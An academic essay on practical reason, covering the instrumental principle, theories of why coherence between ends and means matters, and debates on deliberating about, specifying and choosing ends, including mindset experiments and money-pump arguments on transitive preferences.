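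A principle of this kind is also hard to state correctly. The simplest version is that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever is necessary for it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's case of Professor Procrastinate seems to be a counterexample. An editor has asked him to review a book, and he ought to do so. He can't write the review unless he accepts the invitation, but if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write it. Many people think he ought to decline. His colleague Professor Dispatch, who has the same invitation but would write the review, ought to accept.

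Benjamin Kiesewetter defends the simple principle by pointing out that rejecting it leaves Procrastinate unable to do everything he ought to do, since he ought to write the review and also ought to decline the invitation. Under Raz's principle, by contrast, people have reason to follow a plan only if it has a reasonable chance of success, so Procrastinate has little reason to accept. But he has so little reason only because he is lazy, and the editor might fairly complain that his laziness shouldn't excuse him.

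Some means are objectionable in themselves. Suppose you have reason to improve your college's policy, but changes need a unanimous vote and one old professor resists them all, so the only way to improve the policy is to kill him. One response is that you have no reason to kill him, so the principle fails. Another is that you do have a reason, but the reasons against killing him outweigh it so heavily that it would be bizarre to mention it. The version of the principle about what you *ought* to do may survive either way. Having to murder someone to improve the policy is a strong reason against trying to improve it, so it may not be true that you ought to.

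Raz takes the second approach to a similar case. Broome objected that if you have reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, the facilitative principle gives you reason to kill yourself, even when you could eat the good lunch in front of you instead. Raz answers that reasons against an act, however strong, don't show that there is no reason for it.

Other difficulties come from applying the principles twice. In an example of Ryan Millsap's, Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. He therefore has reason to bake a loaf. Baking a giant loaf would be one way to do that, but it would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake. If reasons pass both to necessary means and to sufficient ones, a worse result follows:

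1. The treasurer has reason to open the clinic.
2. If she opens the clinic, then she either opens the clinic or burns down the town hall. Doing one or the other is therefore necessary for opening the clinic, and she has reason to do one or the other.
3. Burning down the town hall is sufficient for doing one or the other.
4. So she has reason to burn down the town hall.

By the same argument, anyone who has a reason for one thing would have a reason for everything. A sensible principle has to exclude "means" like the one in step 2, which do nothing to bring about the end.

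These disputes matter for the ruler's case because Raz uses his view of reasons to argue against the wide formula. On his view, if the ruler has a reason to avoid incoherence, and intending the killing is one way to avoid it, then the ruler has a reason to intend the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* gives a convincing reply. Either Broome's hunger case shows that a reason to achieve something isn't always a reason to take each way of achieving it, or it is harmless to admit that the hungry man has such a reason, since other reasons vastly outweigh it. If it is harmless, we can admit the ruler's reason on the same grounds.

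This answer doesn't work against a stronger version of the objection. Suppose the ruler is psychologically unable to give up either his intention or his belief. Then he can comply with the wide formula only by intending the killing. If he ought to comply, and he ought to do whatever is necessary for what he ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing. To avoid this conclusion, one can either reject the principle about necessary means, as Procrastinate's case tempts many people to do, or deny that the ruler ought to be coherent at all.

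### Whether the norm gives anyone a reason

It isn't obvious that the ruler ought to be coherent. Being disposed to take the means to one's ends is no doubt useful in general, but it doesn't follow that there is always a reason to take them. His failure to intend the killing may be to his credit. A reason to be coherent would also have to bear on beliefs and intentions together, but beliefs seem to be supported by evidence, and intentions by what makes an act worth doing.

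Any account of the norm has to cover good and bad ends alike. Kant compared a doctor curing a patient with a poisoner killing a victim, and either could fail to intend what he believes is necessary for his end. We can also consider what each account implies about a poisoner, or an embezzling treasurer, who takes every necessary step.

Korsgaard derives the norm from what it is to will an end. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she writes that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end". A person who wills an end prescribes to herself both the end and the means it requires. She wills the end, rather than merely wishing for it, because she has this commitment, even if she fails to live up to it. People can therefore be irrational about means, and when they are, they break their own commitment.

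R. Jay Wallace objects that people can pursue ends they don't endorse. The man having the affair thinks he shouldn't, and may see nothing good in it. If he hasn't prescribed the end to himself, Korsgaard's account doesn't explain why he is irrational when he neglects the means. Korsgaard also argues that someone who always let timidity, idleness or depression stop her would never really will anything, and so would not exist as an agent. This is plausible about someone who always gives way, but it gives no one a reason not to give way once.

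On Korsgaard's account, the competent embezzler is rational about means because she keeps the commitment she has made. But Korsgaard can say more about the case, because she also argues that we can be required to take means only if some ends are required too.

Bratman's answer covers single occasions better. He holds that we have a reason to govern ourselves and that being coherent about means is part of doing so, which makes each lapse a small failure of self-government. This also gives him a reply about the ruler who can't change his mind. Someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason to be coherent there, and the ruler therefore gets no reason to kill from that source.

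John Brunero doubts that the reason always disappears. The ruler may not know that he is unable to give up power. If he reflects carefully and then decides on the killing, he seems to be governing himself, and the unwanted reason returns. Bratman's account also implies that the competent embezzler had a reason to want her coherence. This is no argument for stealing, since she could have been just as coherent by dropping the theft, but some readers will think her self-command does her no credit.

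Way has suggested a more modest reason. Someone who intends an end but not the means wastes effort, because she keeps monitoring her progress towards something she won't achieve. This fits the treasurer who keeps a date free for the opening of a clinic that she will never apply to open. It also applies to the hesitating ruler, who could avoid the wasted effort by retiring.

In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) argues that the fault lies in the agent's beliefs, because anyone who intends to do something believes that it is possible. The ruler therefore believes that he can stay in power, that this is possible only if he intends the killing, and (if he knows what he intends) that he doesn't intend it. Those beliefs conflict. Raz replies that even if this is true, it doesn't identify what is wrong. False beliefs about what is possible usually do harm by leading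 people to waste effort on the impossible, but the ruler is making no effort. The competent embezzler's beliefs are consistent, and on this point true, so she is not at fault by Wallace's explanation.

Niko Kolodny thinks the norm only seems to bind. Someone whose attitudes are incoherent can usually tell, and she will have, or ought to form, a view about which of them should change. When we call her irrational, we point out what she already thinks she has reason to do. Her view may be mistaken, so she may feel pressure to change an attitude without having a real reason to.

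The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Kolodny's standard with a man who intends to kill his boss and believes that he must poison the office coffee to do it. He knows he should give up the plan, but instead he forms the intention to poison the coffee. By Kolodny's standard he has gone wrong, because he has acted against his own judgement. Yet he also seems to have put something right, since his attitudes now fit together, and the account can't easily explain that. Under the same standard, an embezzler who sincerely believed she had conclusive reason to take the money would be rational, while an equally competent one who knew she should leave it alone would be irrational.

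For Raz, failing to take the means to one's end is an "executive defect", a sign that the capacity to respond to reasons isn't working properly. This capacity is valuable in the way good eyesight is, though good eyesight doesn't guarantee that there is anything worth seeing. If a murderer bungles his plan because he is distracted, the better result is luck. His thinking was still defective, even though he had no reason to think more clearly on that occasion. The competent embezzler doesn't have this defect, so whatever is wrong with her is something else.

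Critics say that this view makes the norm too much like a diagnosis of how well someone is functioning. If a friend intends to catch a train and won't leave the house, we tell her to do something about it, and she feels some pressure to. Saying that her capacities are working badly doesn't explain that pressure. Raz can answer that it comes from the good reason she usually has to catch the train. This answer is less convincing for the man who thinks his affair is a mistake, because he may have no good reason to continue it.

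Brunero himself explains the conflict without appealing to reasons. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the agent carries it out. Suppose the ruler intends to keep power and believes he will keep it only if he intends the killing, but doesn't intend the killing. If his belief is true, he will lose power and his intention will fail. If he keeps power, his belief was false. So his attitudes can't all succeed. This seems the clearest account of what incoherence is. But by itself it gives the ruler no reason to care that he is incoherent, and everyone else has a reason to hope that his intention fails. The competent embezzler's attitudes all succeed, because success in this sense doesn't depend on whether the end is good.

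All these accounts assume there is a distinct way of going wrong about means. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, denies that rationality about means needs a norm of its own. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying each block is part of building the house rather than a means to having built it, and buying the blocks beforehand is a precondition. Sylvan thinks most of what philosophers call taking means is like this, and that a person's smaller intentions are rational because she acts for the sake of something she values. Treating one's own actions purely as means is a kind of alienation, familiar from factory work done only for the wage.

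This dispute is partly about a word. This report counts parts and preconditions as means, but a treasurer who intends to open a clinic and won't apply for the licence goes wrong whether or not we call the application a means. Sylvan accepts that attitudes can fail to fit together, but wants to explain this by the agent's values. This explanation has an unusual consequence for bad ends. An embezzler who values wealth can be rational relative to that value, however objectionable it is. An embezzler who carried out the same scheme flawlessly but saw no point in it would show skill, and perhaps a lot of knowledge, but no practical rationality.

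## How ends are chosen and revised

Nobody is born wanting to open a clinic or rob a charity, so the treasurer must have acquired her end somehow. If reasoning could have played no part in that, critics of her reasoning can fault only the steps she took afterwards.

### Aristotle's denial

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate "not about ends but about means". A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order.

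Many commentators have refused to take literally Aristotle's claim that we deliberate about means and not ends. It seems to imply that desire alone determines our ends, which is Hume's view and one that Aristotle's admirers don't want to attribute to him. It also seems false, since a doctor presumably once deliberated about whether to become one.

The usual solution starts from the Greek phrase that translators render as "means", which is literally "the things towards the end". Wiggins (1980) argues in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that the phrase covers two relations. A thing can be towards an end by causing it, as a drug causes relief from pain, or by being part of it, so that having the thing counts as achieving some or all of the end. If people deliberate about things of the second kind, they deliberate about what their ends consist in. Wiggins thinks Aristotle regarded this as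 an intellectual problem and assigned it to practical wisdom, which combines skill in deliberation with a correct grasp of what is good. Aristotle also says that choices reveal character better than actions do. Wiggins argues that this makes most sense if a self-indulgent man's choices show what he wrongly takes a good life to be.

Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, defends the literal reading. If "the things towards the end" include what the end is, she argues, then "deliberating about the end" no longer means anything, and a distinction that Aristotle repeats in several works is lost. When Aristotle describes inquiry into happiness, he also never uses his verb for deliberating, but writes of considering, examining, searching for and defining it. For him, people deliberate only about what they have the power to bring about or change, and it is not up to anyone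 what human flourishing consists in.

On Cammack's reading, Aristotle's denial that we deliberate about ends covers much less than it seems to. Aristotle usually ascribes ends to actions and arts, as when he calls health the end of walking. The only ends he ascribes to people as such are flourishing and its constituents, like friendship and honour. Everything else we would call a person's end, such as going for a run or having an amusing evening, is a means from that person's point of view, so they can deliberate about it. They can also deliberate about becoming a doctor as a way to flourish, but they don't then choose healing as a further end, because healing is simply what doctors do.

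Cammack's account of what Aristotle meant by deliberation is persuasive. A line in the *Politics*, translated as saying that well-being depends on choosing a right end, looks like evidence against it, but the Greek means only that the end is correctly laid down. Cammack shows that English translators have added the word "choice" in similar places.

Her further argument, that Aristotle was right, is weaker. She argues that if we chose our ultimate ends, we could explain our choices only by our desires, so interpreters who try to save Aristotle from this position end up committing him to it. But a person might choose an end because it is good, and whether it is good need not depend on the person's choice. For example, the treasurer can choose to reduce infant deaths without having chosen that infant deaths are bad.

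On Cammack's reading, Aristotle thinks ends are subject to reason, since people can find out what flourishing is and can get it wrong. A man who pursues wealth without limit has, on this view, the same ultimate end as everyone else but misunderstands the place of money in it. Modern writers who defend deliberation about ends mostly use "end" for anything a person aims at, as we do here, and in that sense the embezzler's money is her end.

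### Making a vague end definite

Aurel Kolnai replied to Aristotle in his 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*. His examples of ends include buying a dress, taking a holiday and relieving a headache. In Cammack's summary, Kolnai's final position is that such ends serve broader "themes" or "interests". One could therefore object that what Kolnai calls ends are really means.

Wiggins's examples are harder to dismiss. People often start with only a vague description of what they want, such as a good life, a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday. They have to work out what would count as having it before they can look for what would cause it. In a passage that Cammack quotes, Wiggins calls this kind of deliberation "a search for the best specification" and says that until it succeeds "there is no room for means".

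The fullest account of specification is Henry Richardson's. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents it as a relation between two ends or two norms, distinct both from deducing a conclusion from a rule and from finding means to an end. In simplified form, his definition has four conditions. One end specifies another if:

1. they are norms of the same type (a prohibition can't specify an end);
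2. anything that fully satisfied the specific one would also satisfy the original;
3. the specific one adds content, for example about what is to happen, where, when, how, by whom or for whom;
4. none of the added content is irrelevant to the original.

Suppose a student wants a good career and decides that for her this means practising medicine in a small town, with her evenings free. She can't deduce this from "a good career", because many other lives would also satisfy that end. Years of such practice would be the good career itself, whereas medical school would be a means to it. Under the fourth condition, "a good career and a sailing boat" wouldn't count as a specification, because the boat has nothing to do with careers.

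*Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the book that contains Richardson's chapter, opens with the decision to have children. A professional in a rich country who worries that population growth will cause too much pollution may decide to have at most one child. If she started out wanting to be a parent, she has made that end more specific. A poor woman in a developing country may be so disgusted by the world's injustice that she refuses to bring a child into it. If she too once wanted to be a parent, she has given up that end, because remaining childless cannot satisfy it.

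The account so far would let the student pick a specification at random. Richardson argues in his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), that she should specify each end in the way that best fits all her ends together. Trained perception helps her notice which ends are at stake in her situation. The professional stops at one child because she also cares about pollution, and a second child would serve one of her ends at the expense of another. Similarly, a treasurer who wants to provide medical care and also cares about the district's poorest families has reason to choose a free clinic over one that charges fees.

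Judging fit is difficult when the ends have no common measure. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that rational choice requires one. According to Eugene Garver's review of the book, Richardson replies that Sidgwick wrongly expected our firmest judgements about what is good to be the most general. Many of them are concrete. The treasurer may be quite sure that turning away a sick child would be wrong, and much less sure of any theory that explains why. She can use her judgement about the child to settle what her clinic is for without first putting a dollar value on treating the child.

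Fit is a real constraint, but only on how a person's ends relate to one another. An embezzler who cares only about money and comfort can specify "be rich" in a way that fits her other ends well. Whether a set of ends must also pass tests of consistency or full information is a further question. Richardson recognises a related worry in a later chapter, *Ultimate ends* (1994). The people in his examples of reasoning about ultimate ends start with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, so it may be no surprise that they reach respectable conclusions. He also takes seriously the suspicion that ordinary people never deliberate that far, and tries to answer it with fairly long fictional stories in which they do.

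Cammack objects to specification, arguing that it only finds means to a vaguer end. Martha Nussbaum gave running two miles five times a week, except in heavy rain, as her specification of one component of health. Cammack replies that words have meanings for a whole linguistic community, so there is no such thing as what counts as exercise *for Nussbaum*, and running is just her chosen means to exercise. A trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night of television are three possible means to an amusing evening, and nobody has to define "amusing" before deciding against pool. Schmidtz makes a similar point about constitutive means. Someone wondering which tie to put on may never have questioned wearing a suit.

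The objection works for exercise and suits, where we know well enough what we want before we look for ways to get it. It is less convincing when the end is too vague to rank the options. Cammack considers whether a doctor's purpose is to prolong life no matter what or to spare pain. She says this is for the community to decide as a general question about medicine, but that in the case of one patient the two are competing means to "treating well". But the doctor can't choose between them by asking which would produce more good treatment, because she won't know what good treatment of this patient is until she has chosen. It seems better to say that she is settling her end. Either way, she is reasoning, and her conclusion will determine which drugs count as means.

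Specification can't explain every change of end, since it always keeps the original end in some form. Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more he sees of medical training and practice. He has replaced one end with another after learning what the first involved, rather than working out what being a doctor means for him.

### Changing an end because of what it costs

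Changes like this were central to the work of the American philosopher John Dewey. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he treats an end as something like a hypothesis. A person faces some difficulty or lack and forms what Dewey calls an end-in-view, a proposal about what would put things right. She then works out what reaching it would take and what else would follow. If it would take too much or do too much harm, she changes the proposal. If she goes ahead, she can see whether the result resolves the original difficulty and learn something about which ends to adopt next time.

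Dewey illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic story of the origin of roast pork. Villagers discover the dish when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want more. Dewey argues that the villagers are ridiculous only because we don't value ends separately from the means they require. If roast pork had a fixed value whatever it took to get it, burning down houses would be a sensible way to cook it.

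Dewey also describes the doctor differently from Aristotle. In his account, doctors formed their general idea of health by examining what patients suffered from and what relieved it, and they go on correcting it in the same way. They don't begin with an idea of health as an end in itself and then look for ways to produce it. On this view, the treasurer shouldn't treat "a clinic" as settled while she looks for a building. Suppose she finds that rent would take two-thirds of the fund, and that most of the district's patients need only a nurse who can visit them at home. She found these facts while looking for means, but they are evidence about whether a clinic was the right end.

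Dewey thought it dangerous to exempt ends from this kind of test. According to Garver, he believed that faith in ultimate ends contributed to fanaticism. In 1938 Dewey replied to Leon Trotsky, who had defended revolutionary violence by appeal to the liberation of mankind. Dewey accepted that end but argued that someone who held it seriously would examine every means likely to achieve it and judge each by its probable consequences. Trotsky had instead deduced the means, class struggle, from a supposed law of history, which protected both the means and the end from the evidence.

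A follower of Hume can accept much of this. When the treasurer decides that a clinic costs too much, she must be comparing it with other things she wants the money for, and she hasn't tested those other ends. Dewey would answer that she can test them later, when they prove expensive in turn. People can revise each end while holding others fixed, much as a sailor can replace a ship's planks one at a time. This is a fair answer to the charge that some ends must always be beyond criticism. But cost alone doesn't show that an end wasn't worth having. If someone gives up a cure for her illness because she can't afford it, the price gives her no reason to think that health isn't worth wanting.

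Ends that are open to revision are less secure, because someone who adopts an end on the strength of one argument may later abandon it because of another. Garver notes that some people may see this as a reason not to reason about ends. He suggests that Mill and Sidgwick also had practical motives for denying that people could deliberate about ends, since they wanted to protect people from having to defend their way of life in public.

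### Choosing an end in order to have one

Specification and revision both start from an end the agent already has. Schmidtz considers people who lack one, such as Kate, a teenager who wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She decides that surgery would give her the career she wants, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

Kate's original end was to acquire some ends. Schmidtz calls an end like this "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Looking for a spouse and choosing a subject to study at college can be maieutic ends too. Maieutic ends let Schmidtz answer Russell while keeping the idea that rational choice is the choice of means. Kate can ask which career would meet her need for one. This is a question about means, but the career she chooses by answering it is a final end.

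Schmidtz argues that Kate can pursue surgery as a final end even though she chose it as a means to having a career, because her reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. He cultivated his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but he won't necessarily stop wanting to write when he retires. An instrumental end also depends on the further end it serves. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, and stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to go on. Her wish to settle on a career, however, disappeared only because she settled on one, and she still has the same reasons for doing surgery.

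She may still *value* having a career. Schmidtz compares this to his car, which he always values but would pursue only if he left it on a hill and the parking brake failed.

The objection is harder to answer if we consider a broader end. Besides a career and a spouse, Kate wants things to live for, and no single choice permanently satisfies that wish. Perhaps she pursues everything else for its sake. Schmidtz imagines that Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If her devotion to him had been a means of having someone to live for, it should now end, and she should start looking for somebody else. She can't do this, although she remembers once thinking there were many possible husbands for her. Over the years she has become devoted to this particular man, and her devotion no longer depends on the need that first led her to look for a husband.

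Schmidtz concedes that some people pursue their careers only for the money or to keep busy. Why people pursue the ends they chose is an empirical question. His examples show that an end can become final in the way Kate's did, which is enough to refute the claim that nobody could rationally choose a final end, but they don't show how often this happens.

He then asks whether a chain of justifications must stop at an end the agent simply has. He gives three models, each extending the one before.

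| | What it adds | The end it leaves unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Kate chooses surgery in order to settle on a career, and settling on a career is part of finding something to live for. | Finding something to live for |
| Second model | Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and so helps her to survive. | Survival |
| Third model | Survival allows her to pursue surgery and her other final ends. | None |

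The third model is a circle, which Schmidtz thinks is harmless because each link is a factual claim about what helps to bring about what. The model also describes a change over time. Kate begins with a bare instinct to survive, which would weaken if she never found anything to survive for. Once she has found it, she also needs to survive for the sake of her patients and her husband. Bernard Williams had written that there must be at least one reason "for which no further reason is given". Schmidtz suspects that people who agree with this are picturing the first end as the foundation of a building. He prefers to compare it to a launching pad, which a rocket needs to take off and then leaves behind.

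This shows that a person's ends can all support one another, but terrible ends can too. An embezzler might live for her growing fortune, which gives her a reason to stay alive, and staying alive lets her add to it. Schmidtz claims only to have shown that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". His argument also depends on a psychological fact about people like Kate. He admits that it doesn't apply to someone who has no wish to live, unless another desire, such as to avoid boredom, plays the same role.

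### What the choice depends on

Many careers would satisfy Kate's wish for a career, so that wish gives her no basis for choosing among them. Schmidtz suggests that she ask how much each would give her to live for. He has no formula for this, and compares his suggestions to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, which describes success but not how to achieve it.

One suggestion is that someone who wants to be good at what she does should choose ends she can pursue well. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends all find her playing intolerable, so it will never satisfy her wish to be good at what she does. Another suggestion is that an end should be hard enough to absorb a person without overwhelming her. People who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. Coaching children's football may give someone more to live for than trying to end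 world hunger, even if she thinks ending hunger matters more.

Satisfaction is an unreliable guide to whether we chose our ends well, because our ends change what we are able to care about. A chess grandmaster may find chess extremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. He might be entirely content with his choice and still have less to live for than if he had chosen differently. Schmidtz adds that we should be slow to conclude this about any actual grandmaster, and even slower to stop him from playing.

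If Kate can't rank the careers, she may have to pick one and hope to grow into it. This is rational when further delay would do more harm than good. The same is true of means. A man who needs a car but finds no model clearly best is better off buying one of them than continuing to walk.

All these suggestions rely on things Kate already cares about, such as being competent and being useful to other people. Harry Frankfurt argued that this is unavoidable, because a person can consider what his final ends should be only if his "volitional nature is in certain respects already fixed". Someone who cared about nothing would have no grounds for preferring any end to another, and couldn't even regard the question of how to live as important.

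Schmidtz accepts the point, but thinks it limits the choice of ends less than one might expect. What a person cares about has to be stable while she chooses, but it can change later, as Frankfurt himself allowed. Childhood is the basis of adult life, for example, yet people outgrow it. Earlier choices also shaped some of what is fixed today, since people form their characters partly by what they repeatedly do. So Kate can't choose her current concerns at the moment she relies on them to make a choice, but she may have done much to shape them over the previous twenty years. Frankfurt's point does rule out choosing ends without already caring about something. It also means that a person with an unlucky starting point depends on whatever in her present concerns might lead her out of it.

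### Growing into a value

Kate's decision is also difficult because she is choosing an end that she expects to care about more deeply later, for reasons she can't yet fully appreciate. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the ordinary method of rational decision fails for such choices.

Paul's best-known example is the decision to have a first child. Paul argues that a person can't know what having a child will be like for her until she has one. Having one may also change what she cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both gives a person knowledge she could get in no other way and changes her as a person. Without that knowledge, the would-be parent can't assign a value to the outcome "I have a child" when she calculates expected utility. Even if she had the correct value, her preferences might change, so she would still face the question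 of whether it should reflect her current preferences or those she would have as a parent. For example, she may rank her career above family life now and know that she would reverse the order as a parent.

In one thought experiment, someone offers you the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say that they love it and that no human could understand. Their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether you should accept, because becoming vampires may have given them the preferences that make them approve of it. Similarly, surveys of contented parents may show only that parents come to want the lives they have.

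Paul allows that people can rationally choose to have children in order to discover who they would become, or choose not to because they would rather not find out. This offers a way to decide, but it is an odd description of most parents, who simply want a child. Paul's argument also applies only to decisions that depend on what the experience will be like. The professional who stops at one child because of pollution has a reason that doesn't depend on what having a second would be like.

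Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), doubts that such changes usually depend on a single decision. People become parents, music lovers or doctors over years, as they gradually learn to see the value of what they are doing. Callard calls this process aspiration and distinguishes it from ambition, in which a person pursues something, such as money or fame, whose value she thinks she already understands.

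Callard gives the example of a student in a music appreciation class who wants to love classical music but doesn't yet, and who may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake until the end of a symphony. She listens because she hopes to come to appreciate something whose value she now sees only dimly. Her reason isn't the chocolate, and it isn't the beauty of the music either, since she can't yet hear it. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a better reason she expects to have later. She knows that her present grasp of the value is defective, and she treats her future self as the better judge of it.

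This gives Callard a partial answer to Paul. The student doesn't have to choose between her old and new preferences from a standpoint outside both, because at each stage she has some grasp of the value and can build on it. A person who looks after her sister's children, and finds that she minds the noise less each month, is in a similar position with parenthood. But she still can't try out the last step, becoming a parent herself, in advance, and she can't easily reverse it if it disappoints her.

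Schmidtz had allowed for a similar case, in which a student who feels ambivalent about every subject chooses philosophy partly because she expects to come to see it as good in itself. He thinks her choice is rational because it serves an end she already has, whereas Callard thinks it is fully justified only by the value she is trying to learn. Callard's view fits the music student better, because she would miss the point if she listened to symphonies merely to have something to live for. But it carries a risk that Schmidtz's avoids. A recruit to a cult may also see only dimly what its members value, and trust that she will understand once she is one of them. If the value isn't there, she may be unable to tell from the inside.

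### Thinking before and after a decision

Psychologists have tested whether people think differently when choosing an end than when planning how to reach it. Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer compared making a decision to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. They predicted that before deciding, people weigh what their options are worth and how likely they are to succeed. Afterwards, people would think about when, where and how to act, and become "narrow-minded partisans of their plans of action".

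The first study in *Thought Contents and Cognitive Functioning in Motivational versus Volitional States of Mind* (Heckhausen and Gollwitzer, 1987) involved 82 female students who expected to take a creativity test by making up a story from a set of pictures. Half had to choose between colour and black-and-white pictures, and the experimenter would assign a set to the others. She interrupted each student before or after the choice or assignment and asked what had been going through her mind. Two raters then counted the thoughts of each kind.

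| Average number of thoughts | Before choosing | After choosing | Before assignment | After assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the options | 3.34 | 0.79 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| How to write the story | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Irrelevant to the task | 1.30 | 2.57 | 3.21 | 3.60 |

Students who still had a choice to make thought about the merits of the options far more than anyone else did. The evidence that students turned to planning once they had chosen is much weaker. Thoughts about how to write the story became more common but remained rare, and daydreaming and other irrelevant thoughts mostly replaced the weighing of options. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer suggest that the task needed little planning. They also acknowledge that the students were choosing between means, since everyone had the same goal of doing well on the test. The study therefore compares people before and after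 a decision about means, and leaves open whether a choice between ends would have the same effect.

Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's second study measured how many words 64 women could remember in order. Among those interrupted before choosing, the average rose from 5.13 words in a practice session to 5.63. Among those who had already chosen, it stayed at about 5.2. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer conclude that people are more open to new information while they are undecided, but each group had only 16 women.

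Two later experiments, in Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller (1990), *Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets*, tested whether these ways of thinking carry over to unrelated matters. The first is closer to a real choice of ends. Some male students at Bochum listed the good and bad consequences of a personal decision they hadn't yet made, such as whether to change their degree subject. Others planned when, where and how to take the five most important steps in a project they had already settled on, such as moving out of their parents' home. A control group looked at photographs of nature. Everyone then continued three unfinished fairy tales, including one about a king who had to go to war and had nobody to look after his daughter.

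Students who had been deliberating wrote an average of 1.00 episodes in which a character weighed what to do or asked for advice, compared with 0.71 in the control group and 0.38 among the planners. They wrote fewer episodes in which a character carried out a solution or thought about how to, averaging 5.81, compared with 6.94 in the control group and 7.85 among the planners. All three groups wrote mainly about action, as one would expect in a fairy tale, so a difference of about half an episode of deliberation is small in absolute terms.

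In the second experiment, students at Munich saw slides of people facing a decision, along with what those people were thinking. An elderly lady deciding whether to invite her grandchildren for the summer, for example, thought about consequences (they might help in the garden or break her good china) and about a step she could take (speaking to her daughter first). Students who were about to make their own choice later recalled more thoughts about consequences than about steps, by 7.29 to 4.88. Students who had just chosen recalled more thoughts about steps, by 8.17 to 6.11, and a control group recalled the two about equally. However, the groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in their recall of consequences alone.

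Later work supports the general pattern, with exceptions. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) cite thought-sampling studies from 1995 and 2001 that agree with the original one. Direct replications of the fairy-tale and recall experiments are hard to find. Keller and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Mindsets affect risk perception*, describe research in which people rated their own risk higher while deliberating than while planning. They consider the deliberators more realistic, but add that changing how people see a risk doesn't always change what they do about it.

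Other results have been less consistent. In *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, 151 people predicted how long their personal goals would take, and those in a planning frame of mind gave shorter estimates. A second study, with 78 people, only partly reproduced this result. In *The effects of pre-intervention mindset induction on a brief intervention*, a pilot trial with university students, the investigators expected planners to be less open to feedback about their drinking. The planners nevertheless drank less afterwards, and the investigators could not explain why.

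If the pattern holds, Dewey's advice is harder to follow, because the drawbacks of an end often come to light only during planning, when people seem least inclined to ask whether the end is worth having. The treasurer who has chosen her clinic will notice that the rent is high, but she may treat this as a problem to solve rather than as evidence against the clinic. *Changing behavior using the model of action phases* (Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2020) recommends giving people who haven't yet decided on a goal reasons to pursue it, and giving people who have decided help with how. This is sensible if the decision was good, but someone who has settled on a clinic she can't afford, or on embezzlement, needs to reconsider whether to pursue the goal at all.

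## Testing ends for consistency and full information

Someone reconsidering an end needs something to check it against. Because people disagree about what is worth wanting, several philosophers have looked for tests that don't require a list of worthwhile ends. A critic can apply these tests by asking whether a person's aims fit together or whether she would keep them if she knew the facts.

### Consistent preferences

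Tests of consistency usually apply to preferences, since a person's ends show in how she ranks outcomes. The best-known requirement is transitivity:

*If you prefer A to B, and B to C, then you prefer A to C.*

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme from moderate followers of Hume. Both believe that no preference is irrational on its own, even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's little finger. Only moderate Humeans add that some preferences are irrational in combination, such as those that violate transitivity. They can therefore criticise a person's preferences without saying which of them to give up.

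Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The usual argument that something is wrong with him is the money pump. Suppose Maurice is due to stay at home, and each of his preferences is strong enough that he would pay a dollar to act on it. A travel agent makes him three offers in turn:

1. He pays a dollar to go mountaineering instead of staying at home.
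2. He pays a dollar to visit Rome instead of going mountaineering.
3. He pays a dollar to stay at home instead of visiting Rome.

Maurice is back where he began and three dollars poorer, and the agent can start again.

A common reply is that if Maurice knows about all three offers in advance, he can reason backwards from the last one. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave him at home and three dollars poorer. He prefers mountaineering to that, so he will refuse the second offer. He therefore accepts only the first, paying one dollar to go mountaineering, which he prefers to staying at home.

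Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this reply but describes another series of offers, in which foresight is what costs Maurice his money:

1. He can pay a dollar to stay at home and hear no more offers.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange staying at home for Rome, free of charge.
3. If he refuses again, he can exchange staying at home for mountaineering, also free.

Maurice would accept the third offer, so if he refuses the second, he will go mountaineering. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, so he would accept the second. So if he refuses the first, he will go to Rome, and he would rather stay at home and be a dollar poorer. He pays the dollar, although he could have stayed at home for nothing by refusing all three offers.

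An earlier money pump also worked against people with foresight, but only on the assumption that they would trust themselves to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find that assumption implausible. The new series doesn't need it, because Maurice reasons that he should stop at the first offer.

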